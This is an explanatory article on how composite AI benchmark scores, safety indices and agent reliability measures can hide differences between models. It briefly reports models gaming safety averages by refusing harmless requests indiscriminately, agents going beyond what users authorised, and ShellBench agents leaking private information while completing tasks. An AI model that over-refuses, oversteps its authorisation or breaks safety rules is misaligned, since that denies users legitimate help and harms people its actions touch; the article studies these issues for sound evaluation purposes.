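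score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b determines how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and the original GPT-4 has 1.60. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1, their formula predicts scores of 66% for GPT-5 and 40% for GPT-4. With a slope of 4, it predicts 93% and 17%. A computer program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce 1,324 known scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set both by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities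 Index.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models showed roughly the reverse pattern. The formula counts these differences as prediction errors.

The formula also uses every benchmark score as reported. A hidden requirement that lowers all models' scores about equally makes the benchmark look harder but hardly changes the estimated capabilities. But if some models meet the requirement because they remember the original code, the formula will give them higher capability estimates.

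The scale of a composite index can also change between versions. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, wanted to follow models over more than two years, but Artificial Analysis rescales its composite index whenever it revises the benchmarks, so they had to estimate their own capability scale from the individual benchmark scores. Readers who compare index values from different dates need to check that the index was calculated the same way each time.

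### Averaging tests that reward opposite behaviour

Weights matter most when an index contains tests that reward conflicting behaviour. Suppose a safety index averages three tests that reward a model for refusing harmful requests and one that rewards it for answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. A model that refuses everything scores 100% on the first three and 0% on the fourth, for an average of 75%. A model that responds correctly to 70% of the requests in each test averages 70%, so the index ranks it below the model that refuses everything, even though that model is useless.

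Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found this conflict when they analysed the results of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusals, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which penalises needless ones, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A single factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three factors explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that an unweighted average hides the trade-off, and that a model can raise its average by refusing more requests indiscriminately.

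Changing the weights can't solve this. Sha and Zhao prove that if scores on two tests have a correlation of ρ, no average with positive weights can have a correlation with both of them higher than

√((1 + ρ) / 2).

For ρ = 0.96 the limit is 0.99, so an average represents both tests well. For ρ = −0.7 the limit is only 0.39, so an average is a poor measure of at least one of the two behaviours, whatever the weights.

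Benchmarks for agents can conflict in the same way. TiGanEval rewards an agent for going beyond the instruction to meet the user's needs, while tests of overreach penalise it for going beyond what the user authorised. An agent that acts freely on its guesses may score higher on TiGanEval and lower on the overreach tests than a cautious agent. If their averages are equal, a user can't tell from the average which agent might delete a database.

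### Two agents with the same pass rate

Even a single benchmark with sound tests can hide differences like this. Suppose it has 100 tasks, each with five requirements, three stated in the instruction and two left out. Two agents each pass 60 tasks and miss exactly one requirement in each of the other 40.

Agent A does what the user asks but rarely looks beyond the request. It misses 40 requirements, three stated and 37 implicit. Agent B studies the project and asks good questions but often forgets part of the request. It also misses 40 requirements, 36 stated and four implicit.

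Both agents have a pass rate of 60%, and each meets 460 of the 500 individual requirements, or 92%. Ho and colleagues' formula would also assign them the same capability if this benchmark were the only data.

If the user wrote down every requirement, and the agents met all the newly stated ones, Agent A would pass 97 tasks and Agent B only 64. Fuller instructions would therefore solve most of Agent A's problems but few of Agent B's. Agent B needs a better way to check its finished work against the request.

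The two kinds of failure also differ in how easily people notice them. In the payment example, Agent B might avoid double charges but fail to retry payments that never went through. The user asked for those retries and will probably test them. Agent A might retry every payment but charge some customers twice. The user never thought of that problem, so a customer may be the first to notice it.

The equal scores also depend on the benchmark's mix of explicit and implicit requirements. Agent A would win easily on a benchmark with only explicit requirements, and Agent B would win on one with more implicit requirements.

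### The case for a single score

The strongest reason to publish a single score is that people have to choose. A company that picks one model for its staff has to rank the candidates, and a table with 12 columns does not rank them. The company will have to weigh the columns itself, perhaps less carefully than the designers of an index would. A published formula at least lets others examine and criticise the weights.

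Models that are good at one task also tend to be good at others. Across all 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated. Ho and colleagues' single capability number explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results.

Zhang and colleagues found that a single capability score also has economic meaning. They tracked the revenue of model versions on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. A leading version typically lost half of its revenue share within 12 weeks, mostly to newer versions from rivals. Their demand model uses one capability score per version, and its predicted rate of decline matched the actual rate on average across 12 kinds of use. But the rate varied widely by use. A leading version's share of programming work halved in nine weeks, while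 its share of translation work did not decline.

Rankings also often change little after corrections. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro from the leaderboard, about 97% of model pairs kept their order, and nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. Audits of programming benchmarks have lowered scores but left the broad order mostly unchanged.

These arguments support using a single score to separate strong models from weak ones, but they give much less support for using it to choose between the leaders. Removing MMLU-Pro moved the leading model to fourth place, even though the ranking as a whole barely changed. In ShellBench, the top three models are within 1.1 points of each other, or about one task in 100.

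Correlations can also disappear or reverse when the models are more alike. Scores on MATH and MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, had a correlation of about 0.5 across the whole leaderboard but −0.64 in a group of 188 well-known models. Much of the overall correlation arises because larger models do better at almost everything, so it is little help in choosing among several large models.

When scores are close, other factors such as cost may matter more. Koc and colleagues estimate that an attempt costs $1.10 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.19 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Given their pass rates, each passed attempt costs about $1.76 with Astra and $0.31 with Sol. For most everyday work, Sol's lower cost probably matters more than Astra's 1.1-point lead.

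### Reporting completion and safety separately

Evaluators can publish an overall score along with its components. ShellBench has 340 correctness criteria and 381 safety criteria, which cover harmful or prohibited steps such as revealing private information in an email. An attempt must meet both kinds to pass, but the study also counts them separately.

The November 2026 version covered 53,100 attempts by 12 models, and 26,151 of those attempts met the correctness requirements. EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026) reports that 2,589 of these, or 9.9%, failed on safety. The agents therefore completed 49.2% of attempts correctly, but only 44.4% both correctly and safely. In the overall pass rate, revealing private information and forgetting to name a file count as the same kind of failure.

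In *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks*, Faisal (2026) reports that 15.7% of all attempts failed at least one safety check. One in ten correct attempts did so. Together, these figures imply that about 21% of incorrect attempts failed a safety check, roughly twice the rate among correct ones, so correctness and safety were somewhat related.

### Twelve measures of reliability

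*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes 12 measures, based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power assess their systems. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Group | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task over repeated runs |
| Consistency | Choice of actions | 1 − average difference between runs in how often the agent uses each type of action |
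| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − average share of steps that must change to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average variation in cost, time and similar quantities, relative to their mean |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail / normal accuracy, up to 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and tool interfaces change / normal accuracy, up to 1 |
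| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy when the instruction is reworded / normal accuracy, up to 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
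| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a violation |
| Safety | Harm | 1 − average severity of violations, where low is 0.25, medium 0.5 and high 1 |

An agent's outcome consistency is zero on a task that it passes half the time. An agent that always fails gets a perfect score for outcome consistency, because p is 0 on every task, so the measure is useful only alongside the pass rate.

Rabanser and colleagues also combine these measures. Their overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score standing for predictability. They leave safety out, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. They calculate it separately as

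safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity).

Even this score can hide important differences in how often agents commit violations and how severe those violations are. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99, and one that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks gets the same score, 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. Readers need to see compliance and harm separately to tell the two agents apart.

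Rabanser and colleagues applied the measures to 15 models on two benchmarks, GAIA (general research tasks) and τ-bench (simulated customer service). Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Recent models were better at estimating their own chances of success, but they still often passed a task in one run and failed it in the next.

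The agents coped well with tool failures, but some did worse when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning. In experiments that compare full and partial instructions, some of the measured loss could therefore come from new wording instead of missing information. Giving the agents several wordings of each instruction would help separate the two effects.

Faulty grading affects these measures too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24. On the full set, agents looked more overconfident than they were, because a confident, correct agent is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong.

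The study has limits. It used only one harness per benchmark, and a language model judged the safety violations. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the strongest. The overall reliability score is another composite with equal weights, and Rabanser and colleagues advise users to look at the measures that matter for their work.

Separate measures remain informative even when pass rates no longer distinguish agents. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied CORE-Bench v1.1, in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from the published code. The best agent passed all 39 tasks, and the next four passed 38 each. Five agents, run repeatedly, passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32%. Their confidence was also no better than chance at separating successes from failures, so a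 user could not rely on it to decide which results to check. For some models, pass rates also depended heavily on the harness. GPT-5.4 passed 94.9% of tasks in Codex but 51.3% in the CORE-Agent harness, where Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task.

### Reporting results by kind of requirement

None of these measures shows whether an agent failed a requirement the user had stated. A benchmark could report this by labelling each requirement as explicit or implicit and counting the results separately. The table below illustrates this with invented figures for Agents A and B, which both have a 60% pass rate. It divides the implicit requirements into those an agent can infer and those it can learn only by asking the user.

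| Illustration: kind of requirement | Number | Agent A met | Agent B met | What would help the weaker agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in the instruction | 300 | 99% | 88% | Checking the finished work against the request |
| Inferable from the environment or common expectations | 100 | 78% | 98% | Fuller instructions or more investigation |
| Known only to the user | 100 | 85% | 98% | Fuller instructions or questions before starting |

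Without a real or simulated user to ask, the last row would only measure lucky guesses.

Smaller groups also make the figures less certain. With 100 independent requirements, Agent A's 78% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so readers could not reliably use the table to rank agents that differ by only a few points. If the benchmark publishes its labels, readers who disagree with one can move that requirement to another row and recalculate the results.

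With a table like this, the person who will use the agent can decide how to weight the results. A team that writes detailed specifications should give most weight to the first row and would probably choose Agent A. Someone who sends one-line requests and has little time to check the results would probably be better off with Agent B.
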